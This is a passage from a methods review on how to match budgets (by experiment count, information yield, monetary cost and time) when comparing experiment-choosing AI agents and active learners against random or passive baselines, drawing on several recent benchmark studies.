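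For Wen and Liu's campaigns, an expert would need an estimated 8 to 12 hours per campaign, which costs $480 to $720 at $60 an hour. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $10.57 per campaign. Wen and Liu report no score for an expert, so these figures compare costs but not value for money.

Some knowledge can't sensibly be counted against a budget, so the evaluator should state it instead. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for wing design, lists each arm's earlier records, permitted calls to a low-compute approximate model, and number of full simulations. Its four automatic baselines share 62 earlier records, while the agents work from another source, so a reader can see that the arms did not start from the same knowledge. Where possible, it is better to remove the difference by giving the agent the expert's starting point, which Ding and Feng suggest as a next test.

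The active arm also draws on prior knowledge that the experiment budget doesn't count. A language model has been trained on much of the literature that an expert would use, and it may have been trained on the dataset behind a benchmark. Wen and Liu block known sources of the answers during a trial but can't rule out that a model memorised the answers earlier. Liu and colleagues give their variables random names so that knowledge of the subject doesn't help. Another check is to ask the agent for an answer before its first experiment, as Ding and Feng do, and to report that answer's score beside the final one.

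Free starting data can hide the effect of a budget, even when both arms receive them. The nuclease campaign begins with 2,088 measured variants, more than five times the 384 that the agent may order. A model fitted to the free data alone reached 0.82 of the learning mark, and the median after 384 random orders was 0.83. Random data seem to add little there partly because the model had already learned most of what they could offer from the free data.

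### Selecting training data at several sizes

AI developers face a similar choice when they pick training examples from a large pool. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a pool of 665,000 examples that pair images with instructions. The agent selected a subset, a fixed program trained a vision-language model on it, and the agent saw the model's scores on eight tests before selecting again. Each session had ten rounds, and the best round counted as the result. The model scored 28.8 before this training and 37.1 after training on the whole pool.

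Kang and colleagues compared the agents with random subsets and with ICONS and ARDS, two selection methods designed for this kind of data.

| Selected by | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 31.9 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 33.7 |
| ARDS | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.8 | 34.1 |
| ICONS | 33.3 | 33.6 | 33.9 | 34.5 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 | 33.7 | 34.0 | – |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 | 33.8 | – | – |

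Codex's lead over random choice shrinks from 1.4 points at 10,000 examples to 0.7 at 20,000 and 0.6 at 50,000. It never leads ICONS by more than 0.1 points. Reporting only the smallest size, with random choice as the only baseline, would have made Codex look much better.

The agents' ten rounds are also part of their budget. Random choice scores 31.9 on average, but the best of ten random subsets scores 32.5, so allowing random choice the same ten attempts cuts Claude Code's lead at 10,000 examples from 1.8 points to 1.2. Claude Code's best 10,000 examples match 100,000 random ones, but finding them took ten rounds of training on 10,000 examples each, which also adds up to 100,000. LESS, which estimates how much each example would help on the target tasks, uses about as much computation to select examples as ten agent rounds. The difference between its score of 33.6 and Claude Code's 33.7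 is within the spread between runs.

Kang and colleagues tested the human-designed methods, ICONS and ARDS, at each size by drawing random subsets from the sets of examples that the methods' developers had released, rather than rerunning the methods. Running a method to select its best 10,000 examples might have produced a better set than a random part of a larger selection, so the passive arm at small sizes may be weaker than the expert method it represents.

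Published knowledge also helped the agents. In one version, Kang and colleagues required the agent to base every round on a method from a library of summarised research papers. Its best subset of 10,000 scored 34.9, higher than ICONS scored with 100,000. The sessions averaged 34.0 and the worst reached only 32.6, so the library made a very good result possible but not reliable.

Size can matter in the other direction as well. In a second task, Kang and colleagues filtered a pool of captioned images with the amount of training fixed. D4, a method that removes near-duplicates, scored 0.131 when it kept 70 percent of the pool and 0.109 when it kept 30 percent. A filter that keeps the images best matched to their captions scored 0.147 at 30 percent, compared with 0.134 for the full pool. Holding every arm to 30 percent would make D4 look harmful, even though at 70 percent it beats a random half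 of the pool (0.125). Kang and colleagues therefore tested D4 at three sizes, which is still fewer attempts than the agent's ten rounds.

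## Matching by the number of experiments

The most common matching rule gives both arms the same number of experiments. It shows how much the learner gains per experiment, which is what an evaluator needs to know when every experiment uses about the same resources, and far more than choosing the next one does. The rule doesn't count the setup of each round, the wait for one result before the next choice, the computation the model uses to choose, or differences in price between experimental settings.

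Matching by the number of experiments also gives the agent a reason to order the largest experiment available. Suppose a world has one kind of experiment that returns a single reading and another that returns twenty. An agent that always orders the larger kind gets 200 readings from ten experiments. A random arm that picks the kind by coin toss gets 105 on average, so the agent has almost twice as much data even though both arms ran ten experiments.

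### What counts as one experiment

In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) tests one system on three kinds of simulated world that return very different amounts of data per experiment.

| World | One experiment returns | Experiments | Readings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme reaction | One reaction rate | 25 | 25 |
| Patient with type 1 diabetes | 73 glucose and 25 insulin readings over six hours | 6 | 588 |
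| Nerve cell | 20 voltage readings | 10 | 200 |

The enzyme reaction has the largest budget if we count experiments and the smallest if we count readings. Neither count is wrong, but readings from the same experiment share its settings and often its errors, so they are worth less than the same number of readings from separate experiments. For estimating an average, the standard correction is

effective readings = n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·r),

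where n is the number of experiments, m is the number of readings in each, and r is the correlation between readings from the same experiment. Ten experiments with 20 readings each are worth 200 independent readings if r is 0, only 19 if r is 0.5, and 10 if r is 1.

An evaluator who gives the passive arm 200 rows to match those ten experiments may therefore give it far too much data. If each row comes from its own random setting, the passive arm gets data from 200 settings, while the agent gets data from ten. It is safer to count requests to the world, let both arms make the same kinds of request, and also report the number of rows.

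The nuclease campaign in *Autonomous Science Bench* can be described as 384 experiments or as four batches. If budgets are matched by the number of batches, both arms also need the same batch size.

### A yes-or-no question and a full hypothesis

Requests can also be for different kinds of information. In *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026), language models had to identify a hidden automaton, a simple machine that reads a word made of the letters a and b, moves between a few internal states, and then accepts or rejects the word. The agent can ask whether the machine accepts a particular word (a membership query). It can also submit a complete automaton as its hypothesis (an equivalence query), and it then receives either confirmation or a counterexample, which is a word that one machine accepts and the other rejects. Each query counts as one call, whichever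 type it is.

A counterexample can yield much more information than a membership query, which yields at most one bit. If the world always returned the shortest counterexample, one of five letters would also show that the hypothesis is right about all 31 shorter words. Menaged and colleagues limit this extra information by drawing a short counterexample at random.

In one example, the hidden machine accepts every word that contains the letter b. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed a machine that accepts nothing, then one that accepts everything, and then the right one. L* and TTT are classical algorithms for identifying the hidden machine.

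| Learner | Membership queries | Equivalence queries | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| L* | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| TTT | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 2 | 9 |

Gemini makes the fewest total calls but the most equivalence queries. If one equivalence query counts as q membership queries, the totals are 3q for Gemini, 5 + q for L*, and 7 + 2q for TTT. Gemini's total is therefore lower than L*'s only when q is below 2.5, and lower than TTT's only when q is below 7.

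The example is typical of Gemini's runs. The classical algorithms never need more equivalence queries than the hidden machine has states, but Gemini exceeded that number in 92.5 percent of the tasks. On machines with eight or nine states, no model solved more than a quarter of the tasks, while both classical algorithms solved all of them. When Gemini solved machines of this size, it made about 46 percent more calls than TTT, and the gap would probably be wider if equivalence queries were weighted more heavily. The number of calls also leaves out time and money, and some runs took up to 20 hours and cost up to $50.

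Random data have no counterpart to an equivalence query, because data drawn in advance can't depend on a hypothesis that the learner forms later. Most laboratories also can't look up whether a theory is correct. In a comparison with random data, the evaluator should therefore remove equivalence queries from the active arm or report them separately.

Menaged and colleagues set the budget for each task at twice the number of calls that the better classical algorithm needed. This is useful where a good reference method exists, because harder tasks get more experiments and every task can be solved within its budget.

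### Starting data and repeated experiments

Both arms often begin with some data that neither chose. Murphy counts this data in the budget, so the 25 enzyme experiments are 3 fixed ones and 22 that the system chose. Other researchers count only the experiments each arm adds. The two conventions can make the same result look very different. Suppose that in the nuclease campaign, which had 2,088 free measurements, random choice needed 768 orders to match the score an agent reached with 384. The agent needed half as many experiments if only the added ones count, but 87 percent as many (2,472 against 2,856) if the free measurements are included.

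Counting only the added experiments is the better way to compare selection skill, because none of the compared methods selected the shared starting data. The report should still state the size of the starting set. If only one arm received starting data, those experiments count toward that arm's total.

A repeated experiment should count as an experiment, but how much information it adds depends on the simulator. In a real laboratory, four repeats of a measurement with 1 percent noise reduce the error of the average to 0.5 percent. Murphy's enzyme simulator computes the noise from the settings, so an exact repeat returns the same number and the agent learns nothing. An agent could still get the benefit of a repeat by changing the temperature very slightly, which would generally produce new noise. An evaluator who wants realistic repeats should draw new noise for every request.

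When results have no noise, repeating an experiment adds no information, and both arms can do it. Menaged and colleagues counted queries that could not provide new evidence, such as a word the agent had already tested or a hypothesis that earlier answers ruled out. After about 60 calls, these made up about 20 percent of the queries even for the most consistent model. They are a failure of selection and should count against the agent. A random arm can also waste experiments if it draws with replacement. In 20 draws from 20 possible experiments, it runs only about 13 different ones. Drawing without replacement removes this handicap.

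### LLM-AutoSciLab's savings in experiments

Kabra and colleagues report how many more experiments other methods need to match their system, LLM-AutoSciLab. The system uses language models to generate several rival hypotheses, then runs the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most. It chooses experiments this way until the best hypothesis remains stable when refitted to resampled data, then chooses experiments that refine that hypothesis.

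The paper covers three benchmarks. NewtonBench contains altered laws of physics, ActiveSciBench-Chem contains the enzyme reactions, and ActiveSciBench-GRN contains small gene networks. Each gene-network experiment raises or lowers the activity of chosen genes and measures how all the others respond. The success rates below are the percentage of equations with the correct form or, for gene networks, the percentage with every link correct.

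| | NewtonBench | Enzyme reactions | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 57 | 45 |
| Experiments per task | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6 | 35.1 | 31.1 |
| Best active baseline | 24.5 | 31.6 | 4.4 |
| Random or non-adaptive data | 24.1 | 7.9 | 2.2 |
| Experiments the strongest active baselines need to match it | 2.6 to 3.1 times as many | 2.3 to 2.5 times | 3.9 to 4.6 times |

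The gene-network benchmark has a purely random arm. For the other two benchmarks, the nearest equivalent is an equation-search program that works from a non-adaptive design, which the paper's appendix labels "Random". Comparisons with these arms don't isolate skill at choosing experiments, because LLM-AutoSciLab also uses a different learner. Its language model proposes the form of the equation and makes the final choice among the candidates.

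The table's comparison between random data and Bayesian optimisation, an automatic method for choosing experiments, is closer because the same equation-search program analyses both datasets. Bayesian optimisation did about as well as random data on NewtonBench (24.5 against 24.1 percent) and slightly worse on the enzyme reactions (5.3 against 7.9). That is plausible, since the method is usually used to find high values, not to tell equations apart. When Kabra and colleagues removed only the disagreement rule from their own system, performance fell substantially on all three benchmarks. This is better evidence that the choice of experiments matters than the multiples in the last row.

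Those multiples also cover only active baselines. On the gene networks, a passive algorithm called GIES needed just 1.3 times as many experiments, compared with 3.9 to 4.6 times for the active methods. The paper also reports that the second-best baseline on NewtonBench and the gene networks had not caught up at five times the budget. This is hard to reconcile with the multiples, unless the two results use different scores or different subsets of tasks.

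LLM-AutoSciLab may also receive information that the experiment count leaves out. Its memory can include how far an equation found midway through the run is from the true law. If such an equation scores clearly better against the true law, the system keeps it as the final answer. Each of these checks resembles an equivalence query but doesn't count as an experiment.

The multiples also don't show whether the savings justify the computation they require. At each step the system may sample up to 20 hypotheses from a small model before the main model responds, and each equation search runs for 800 iterations. Kabra and colleagues report these settings but not the total tokens, running time or money spent.

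### A direct test against random experiments

Murphy's paper includes a test that holds the learner fixed. The system keeps a pool of candidate rate laws, weights them by how well they explain the data, and asks a language model for new candidates when the fit is poor. An optimisation program then searches for the settings at which the weighted candidates disagree most. The language model proposes laws but doesn't choose experiments, so the test shows the value of this selection rule, not of a language model's judgement about which experiments to run.

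The test used 12 enzyme worlds fixed in advance, with three seeds each. Every run began with the same three observations, at low, medium and high concentrations of the starting material. Each run then added 12 experiments, chosen one at a time in the active arm and at random in the random arm. The score was the squared error of the predicted log rates under new settings, divided by the variance of those log rates.

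Murphy ran both arms with two inference methods. The first finds the best-fitting constants for each law and uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to penalise laws with many constants. The second, sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), keeps 100 weighted sets of constants for each law.

| Inference method | Error with chosen experiments, as a fraction of the random arm's | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
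| BIC | 0.314 | 0.127 to 0.698 |
| SMC | 0.132 | 0.061 to 0.287 |

Choosing experiments clearly helped under both methods, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. With BIC, the error may have fallen by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 7.9. The intervals for BIC and SMC overlap, so it is unclear whether choosing helps more with SMC. These are squared errors, so the typical size of an error fell by less, to about 56 percent of the random arm's with BIC and 36 percent with SMC.

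With chosen experiments, the error under BIC was 0.334 times the error under SMC. The three ratios imply the following errors, scaled so that SMC with random experiments is 100.

| Inference method | Random experiments | Chosen experiments |
|---|---|---|
| SMC | 100 | 13 |
| BIC | 14 | 4.4 |

Switching from SMC to BIC on random data reduced the error about as much as keeping SMC and choosing the experiments. The two methods also penalise complicated laws differently, so the effect of switching includes that difference. An evaluator who compared BIC on random data with SMC on chosen data would have found a near tie and might have concluded that choosing experiments was useless.

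A ratio of errors doesn't show how many experiments the agent saved. If the random arm's error falls in proportion to 1/n, it needs about 48 observations to match the error the active arm reaches with 15 under BIC. If it falls as 1/n², about 27 are enough. Running the random arm at larger budgets would show which rate is closer to the truth.

### Why one budget is not enough

In the threshold search, the average interval from random data is 2^(n+1)/(n+2) times as wide as the agent's after n experiments. This ratio is 1.3 after one experiment, 3.2 after three and 28 after seven. The agent's strategy never changes, so the ratio at any single n is not a measure of its skill.

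The gap can also shrink. Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag (2026), in *The Speed-up Factor*, illustrate active and random learning with two idealised curves that start at the same score and approach the same ceiling of 0.9:

score = 0.9·(1 − e^(−0.2 − x/b)).

Here x is the number of examples added to the starting set, and b determines how slowly the learner improves. It is 150 for the active arm and 600 for the random arm. The formula gives these scores:

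| Examples added | Active | Random | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 600 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| 1,200 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | less than 0.01 |

An evaluator who stopped at 150 would report a huge benefit, and one who stopped at 3,000 would report none.

A quirk of one method can also distort a comparison made at a single budget. When Murphy ran LLM-AutoSciLab on the enzyme reactions with 5 to 25 experiments, its error jumped at exactly 10 because, when picking the final equation, it compared some candidates' scores on the training data with other candidates' scores on held-out data. Correcting this fault reduced the error at 10 about ninefold and left the errors at other budgets unchanged, so a comparison at 10 experiments alone would mostly have reflected the fault.

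The best strategy can also change with the budget. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues, 2019) compared active methods with random choice on two standard image collections. The task was image classification, where an "experiment" is a request for the label of one image. With large budgets, starting at 5,000 labels, the best method on the easier collection led random choice by 3.2 percentage points. That was without data augmentation, the usual practice of training on altered copies of each image. With augmentation, the active methods all scored within 0.4 points of one another. With small budgets, starting at 250 or 500 labels, no active method consistently beat random choice, and some did considerably worse.

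Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain why small and large budgets may call for opposite strategies. In their model, some cases are easy to learn and others are hard. One of their examples has 80 percent easy cases and 20 percent hard ones, with a total error of

0.8·e^(−m1) + 0.2·e^(−0.1·m2),

where m1 and m2 are the numbers of easy and hard examples in the training data. Random sampling splits m examples in proportion, so m1 = 0.8m and m2 = 0.2m. Taking the derivative of each term shows where a little more data would help most. At m = 2, extra data on easy cases reduce the error about 8 times as fast as extra data on hard cases. At m = 10, extra data on hard cases are about 60 times as effective, because the learner has almost mastered the easy ones. The best strategy switches at m = ln(40)/0.78, or about 4.7.

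Experiments with real images followed the same pattern. Hacohen and colleagues built a method that groups similar images and requests a label for the most typical image in each group. It beat all the other methods when labels were scarce, while methods that pick the images the model is least certain how to label did better when labels were plentiful. Picking the most uncertain images did badly at small budgets even when the uncertainty estimates came from a network trained on all the labels, so unreliable estimates from a model trained on a handful of images don't fully explain the poor results.

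Later results on text are less consistent. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, tested four active strategies with seven combinations of text representation and classifier on five datasets. The active strategies scored below random choice in 51.8 percent of comparisons. Results varied widely at small budgets, and by about 5,000 labels every strategy was close to random choice. The choice of representation and classifier mattered more than the choice of strategy. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, active selection fell below random choice in only 7.7 percent of comparisons, though its average gain was about 1 percent.

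All three studies select from a fixed pool of examples, so their exact switching points don't carry over to agents that design experiments, but the underlying reason may well. An agent with six experiments should probably establish the main effects first, while one with sixty can also look for rare exceptions. Different agents would then score best in a test with six experiments and in a test with sixty.

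### The speed-up factor

Instead of fixing the budget and comparing scores, an evaluator can fix the score and compare budgets. Kath and colleagues define the speed-up factor as

S = x(active) / x(random),

where each x is the number of examples an arm adds to the starting set before it reaches a given score. Despite the name, lower is better: an S of 0.25 means that the active arm needs a quarter as many examples, and an S above 1 means that random choice is more efficient.

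For the two curves above and a target score of 0.6, setting 0.9·(1 − e^(−0.2 − x/b)) equal to 0.6 gives x/b = ln(3) − 0.2, or 0.899. The active arm needs 0.899 × 150 = 135 examples and the random arm needs 0.899 × 600 = 539, so S is 0.25. For a target of 0.8 they need 300 and 1,198, which also gives 0.25. S is the same at every target because x appears in the formula only as x/b, so S equals the ratio of the two values of b. In practice, the evaluator fits a curve of this kind to each arm's scores and divides the active arm's b by the random arm's.

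LLM-AutoSciLab's strongest active rivals needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments as it did, which corresponds to factors of about 0.43 to 0.22 on this scale, with those rivals in place of a random arm. Kath and colleagues ran tests on four datasets, each with a different selection method and a single category to recognise. S ranged from 0.22 to 1.83, so the worst method needed 83 percent more examples than random choice.

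The speed-up factor depends much less than the final score on when the comparison stops, but it can mislead if the learning curve is jagged or has barely begun to rise. Kath and colleagues recommend it only when the score improves fairly steadily and has risen at least 20 to 30 percent of the way from its starting value to its ceiling.

A single factor is also accurate only if the ratio is roughly the same at every score. If a strategy does worse than random choice at small budgets and better at large ones, a single factor averages the two results and hides the reversal. The ratio also varies in the threshold search, from 0.028 for a width of 1/128 to only 0.00001 for a width of about one millionth. In such cases the evaluator should report the ratio at several target scores instead of a single factor.

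## Matching by experimental cost

An agent that needs half as many experiments saves nothing if each one costs twice as much. Matching by cost allows for this.

### What a dataset costs

A dataset's cost has a setup price for each round, a price for each experiment that depends on its settings, and a charge for the time until the last result arrives:

C = s·R + c(x1) + c(x2) + ... + c(xn) + v·T

Here s is the setup cost, R is the number of rounds, c(xi) is the cost of an experiment with settings xi, T is the total time in hours, and v is the laboratory's cost per hour of delay.

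Suppose an agent runs 12 enzyme experiments one at a time. Each round costs $40 to set up and takes two hours, and each hour of delay costs $10. The chemicals for an average experiment cost $5, but the agent chooses high concentrations, which cost $15. Its experiments therefore cost $480 for setup, $180 for chemicals and $240 for delay. A passive arm with average settings can run n experiments in one batch if the equipment can hold them, at a cost of $40 for setup, $5n for chemicals and $20 for delay.

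| Costs included | Agent spends | Passive experiments for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | $180 | 36 |
| Chemicals and setup | $660 | 124 |
| Chemicals, setup and delay | $900 | 168 |

"The same cost" can therefore mean 36 passive experiments or 168, so a report has to list the costs it includes. It should also count each cost only once. If the setup price already covers the wages of a technician who waits for results, v should exclude those wages.

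In a simulated world, the evaluator has to set the prices. Liu and colleagues, for example, charge less for an observation than for an intervention. Real price lists are a good source. *BoTier* (2025), which presents a method for optimising several goals at once, calculates the cost of materials for simulated chemical reactions from two suppliers' July 2024 prices. This cost depends only on the settings, so it can be calculated in either arm before anything is ordered. Delay is harder to price, and an evaluator who can't justify a value for v can report the hours separately.

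### Why informative experiments tend to cost more

An experiment usually yields more information if it runs longer, uses more material or has less noise, but each of these makes it more expensive. An agent that looks only for information will therefore tend to choose expensive experiments, so matching by number of experiments gives the active arm a larger budget.

*DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) puts prices on such a choice. Its simulated worlds contain medical data on 54,000 invented people, and the agent has to find the few proteins, out of 2,941, that cause a heart disease. It can analyse the data for free and buy two kinds of experiment. A test on cells costs $150,000, gives a noisy result and shows only the immediate effect of changing a protein, so it misses the proteins that act mainly after a delay. A knockdown, which changes the protein in a living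 organism, costs $400,000, adds no measurement noise and shows the effects over five years.

The largest budget, $2 million, buys five knockdowns or thirteen cell tests. If an evaluator matched five knockdowns with five cell tests, one arm would cost $2 million and the other $750,000. If a coin toss decided between the two for each experiment in a random arm, the average cost would be $275,000 per experiment, and $2 million would buy about seven.

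Most of the 413 experiments that the agents bought were knockdowns, which could be a sensible choice because knockdowns give better data. But when the two leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had $2 million available, they spent 93 and 95 percent of it and scored only 0.13 and 0.07 points out of 100 higher than with no experiments. About half of their experiments targeted a protein that caused the disease, but no agent tested any of the delayed-effect proteins, for which the five-year follow-up would have mattered most. Margolis and colleagues had no arm that bought experiments at random, so it's unclear how much of the problem lay in choosing the experiments and how much in using the results.

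### One set of runs, three measures of cost

The clearest published case in which the measure of cost changes the winner is from 2008, long before language-model agents. It comes from text annotation, where an "experiment" is a request for a person to label a sentence. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, trained a program to tag each word of a newspaper sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They compared four ways to pick the next sentence:

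- at random
- the longest sentence
- the sentence with the most uncertainty, added up over its words
- the sentence on which a committee of three taggers disagreed most

They then plotted the accuracy of the same runs against three measures of cost.

| Cost measured in | Result |
|---|---|
| Sentences | Uncertainty is slightly ahead of the committee, and choosing the longest sentences does well |
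| Words | The committee is ahead of uncertainty, and choosing the longest sentences is worse than random |
| Corrected tags | Random choice narrowly beats all the other methods |

The first plot favours long sentences because it counts a forty-word sentence the same as an eight-word one. Adding up uncertainty over words also favours long sentences. The third measure assumes that the program suggests tags and the annotator is paid for each correction. The active methods tend to pick sentences that the program tags badly, so they also need the most corrections.

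None of these measures is the real cost, which is mostly the annotator's time. Haertel and colleagues had timed annotators in an earlier study, and they fitted this formula to the results:

h = (3.795·l + 5.387·c + 12.57) / 3600

Here h is the time in hours, l is the number of words in the sentence, and c is the number of words whose tag needs correcting. Each word adds about 3.8 seconds, each correction adds 5.4, and each sentence adds a fixed 12.6. An 8-word sentence with one correction takes 48.3 seconds (30.4 + 5.4 + 12.6, with each term rounded). A 40-word sentence with six corrections takes 196.7 seconds (151.8 + 32.3 + 12.6).

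| Measure | Short sentence | Long sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Words | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| Corrected tags | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Seconds | 48.3 | 196.7 | 4.1 |

Counting sentences greatly underestimates the time needed to annotate the long sentence, while counting words or corrections overestimates it. The formula explains only about 18 percent of the variation in annotation time, so it is more useful for estimating the total time for many sentences than the time for one. The estimate also depends partly on the number of corrections, which nobody knows until the annotator has finished.

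To compare methods in hours, Haertel and colleagues introduced the cost-reduction curve. For each level of accuracy, a, it shows the share of the random arm's cost that a method saves:

saving(a) = (random cost to reach a − method's cost to reach a) / random cost to reach a

If random selection takes 10 hours to reach 95 percent accuracy and another method takes 6, the saving at 95 percent is 0.4. A negative saving means random selection is faster. The saving equals 1 minus the speed-up factor, calculated from cost instead of the number of examples. Plotting the saving over the whole range of accuracies shows where the better method changes.

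Random selection took the fewest hours to reach low accuracies, and the summed-uncertainty method saved time only above about 91 percent. Correcting for sentence length helped a great deal. A method that scored each sentence by the program's uncertainty about its best sequence of tags, divided by the number of words, saved 77 percent of the hours at an accuracy of 96.5 percent. Much of the poor result for active selection therefore came from rules that ignored the extra time that long sentences take.

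### Timing real annotators

The hours in that comparison came from a formula, but Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two linguists as they labelled texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One was an expert in the language, and the other had never worked on it. They labelled each morpheme, the smallest part of a word that carries meaning. Each linguist worked on clauses in their original order, clauses chosen at random, and clauses the program was most uncertain about, both with and without labels suggested by the program. This made twelve conditions across the two linguists.

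Baldridge and Palmer compared the non-expert, who annotated random clauses with suggestions, to the expert, who annotated uncertain clauses without them. They consider random clauses with suggestions the non-expert's best condition. The non-expert appeared to do better per morpheme, but the expert, who averaged 4.1 seconds per morpheme to the non-expert's 8.0, was clearly ahead per hour.

Matching by annotation time also changes the measured benefit of choosing examples. The next table shows how much the program's error changed when an annotator labelled uncertain clauses instead of random ones for the same time, averaged over the first 12,500 seconds of annotation.

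| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5.8% lower | 4.5% lower |
| Non-expert | 6.6% lower | 9.1% higher |

The harmful combination was a non-expert, uncertain clauses and suggested labels. Baldridge and Palmer think an annotator may trust the suggestions too much, and the suggestions are least reliable on these clauses. Uncertain clauses led to worse labels even without suggestions. The expert's labels agreed with the original annotation 61 percent of the time and the non-expert's 60 percent, compared with 70 and 74 percent on random clauses. (Part of the expert's disagreement reflects newer views of the grammar.) An informative experiment can therefore cost more and return noisier data. However, the study had only one annotator of each kind, so the differences between them may reflect the individuals rather than their expertise.

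The advantage of active selection can shrink, without disappearing, when cost is measured by the time actually spent. In *Annotation Time Stamps*, Tomanek and Hahn recorded how long two students took to label names of people, places and organisations in news reports about plane crashes. They compared uncertainty-based and random selection at the same final quality.

| | Random | Active | Saving |
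|---|---|---|---|
| Words and punctuation marks | 60,015 | 32,513 | 46% |
| Seconds | about 13,000 | 8,728 | 33% |

The annotator averaged 0.22 seconds per word on random text and 0.27 on chosen text, so matching by words would give the active arm about 24 percent more annotation time.

This suggests a simple test for any result reported as a number of experiments. Let S be the speed-up factor, and let p be the average price of the active arm's experiments divided by the average price of the random arm's. The active arm saves money only if

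S·p < 1.

In this study, S is 0.54 and p is 1.24, so their product is 0.67 and the active arm still saves a third of the cost. The active arm would break even at a price ratio p of 1/0.54, or about 1.85.

### Training runs as experiments

The same test applies when the experiments are computer runs. In the replay study in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, each experiment trained one or more versions of a recommendation model. The study counts each experiment once, although it notes that equal numbers of selected experiments can require different amounts of training.

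In one business setting, every method eventually found the same best model. An agent that chose both the type of experiment and the candidate needed 10.7 selections on average, and random choice needed 18. This gives an S of 0.59, so the agent saves computing time only if its training runs take, on average, less than 1.69 times as long as the random ones. The report doesn't give the training time for each method's selections, so we can't tell whether the agent saved any. Each average comes from only three repeats.

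The cost of some of these experiments is hard to determine because they depend on others. The best model in that setting combined two earlier ones, so reaching it took at least three selections. The cost of such an experiment should include any prerequisites that the arm hasn't yet run, with shared prerequisites counted only once. In the largest setting, 83 of the 348 candidates were combinations, but none of the 15 runs selected one. In the agents' nine runs, no combination became available because the agents never completed all the prerequisites for one.

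The training cost of an experiment belongs in c(x), even though it is computing time. The computing time the agent uses to choose the experiment is a separate cost, and the AgentX report records it that way.

### Batches, rounds and waiting time

An agent can share setup and waiting time across experiments by ordering several at once, but it must then choose each one without seeing the others' results. If the agent in the enzyme example ran its 12 experiments in three rounds of four, its total cost would fall from $900 to $360. A passive arm with the same budget would then get 60 experiments instead of 168. As in the threshold search with setup prices, an agent limited to one experiment per round can lose because of that limit.

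Batching usually makes each experiment somewhat less useful. When *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) tested up to 16 simulated proteins at a time, larger batches needed more tests but fewer rounds to reach a given result. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system that proposes and tests hypotheses on existing datasets, 100 experiments run one after another took about eight hours. Running 500 in batches of five took about the same time, with no reported loss in the number of surprising findings.

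Slautin and Kalinin (2026), in *Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints*, worked out when batches win in an automated materials laboratory. Such a laboratory can often make many alloys at once but must measure them one by one. If m is the time to make a sample or a batch, a is the time to load and align it, and q is the time for one measurement, their model gives

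one sample at a time: m + a + q per sample

a batch of k samples: (m + a)/k + q per sample.

The table applies this to their rough estimates for four instruments. It assumes that a robot takes 30 minutes to make either one sample or a batch of ten from droplets.

| Instrument | Loading (min) | One measurement (min) | Per sample, singly | Per sample, batch of ten | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
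| Scanning probe microscope | 15 | 5 | 50 | 9.5 | 0.19 |
| Photoluminescence | 5 | 0.1 | 35 | 3.6 | 0.10 |
| Laboratory X-ray diffraction | 10 | 20 | 60 | 24 | 0.40 |
| Synchrotron X-ray diffraction | 30 | 0.02 | 60 | 6.0 | 0.10 |

Slautin and Kalinin then simulated the two strategies on invented three-metal alloys. Both strategies adapted to earlier results, but one chose alloys one at a time and the other chose batches of 15 along a straight line through the possible compositions. Choosing one at a time was better throughout when a sample took equally long under either strategy, but batches were consistently better when batching cut the time per sample to 30 percent of that.

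Between these extremes, the better strategy depended on the length of the campaign. With a ratio above about 0.6 to 0.7, choosing experiments one at a time remained better at reducing the model's uncertainty. Below that, batches eventually overtook it, and sooner at lower ratios. If the samples already exist and m is zero, the ratio for laboratory X-ray diffraction rises from 0.40 to 0.70, which is enough to favour choosing one at a time. Because a robot's speed can change which strategy is better, an evaluator who wants to measure the agent's judgement should let it choose its own batch size and tell it how long a round takes.

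Agents may not save time unless the task gives them a reason to. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, each measurement takes 15 minutes. When the budget didn't cover the whole plate, the agent typically found the best well around its seventh measurement, after less than two hours. A random order takes more than three and a half hours on average. But with a budget for all 28 wells, the agent worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best well until measurement 21, after more than five hours. That was reasonable given the budget, and it would be unfair to count those hours against the agent afterwards if its instructions had limited only the number of measurements.

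### Should the passive arm avoid expensive experiments?

If the random arm's experiments are chosen without regard to price, they will include some that no sensible laboratory would order. If the agent knows the prices, part of its lead may come from avoiding these experiments, which a much simpler method could also do.

*How to Purchase Labels?* (Huang and Pinson, 2025) compares two active methods with two simple baselines when data prices differ. A buyer wants to improve a model of house prices and can purchase the missing sale prices of individual houses, each from a different seller. One active method picks the house whose price the model predicts with the greatest variance, and the other the house on which a committee of models disagrees most. The first baseline, "random sampling corrected", draws houses at random but adds a sale price to the model only if it improves the model. The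 second buys the cheapest data first. Each method stops once it has reduced the variance of the model's estimates by 20 percent.

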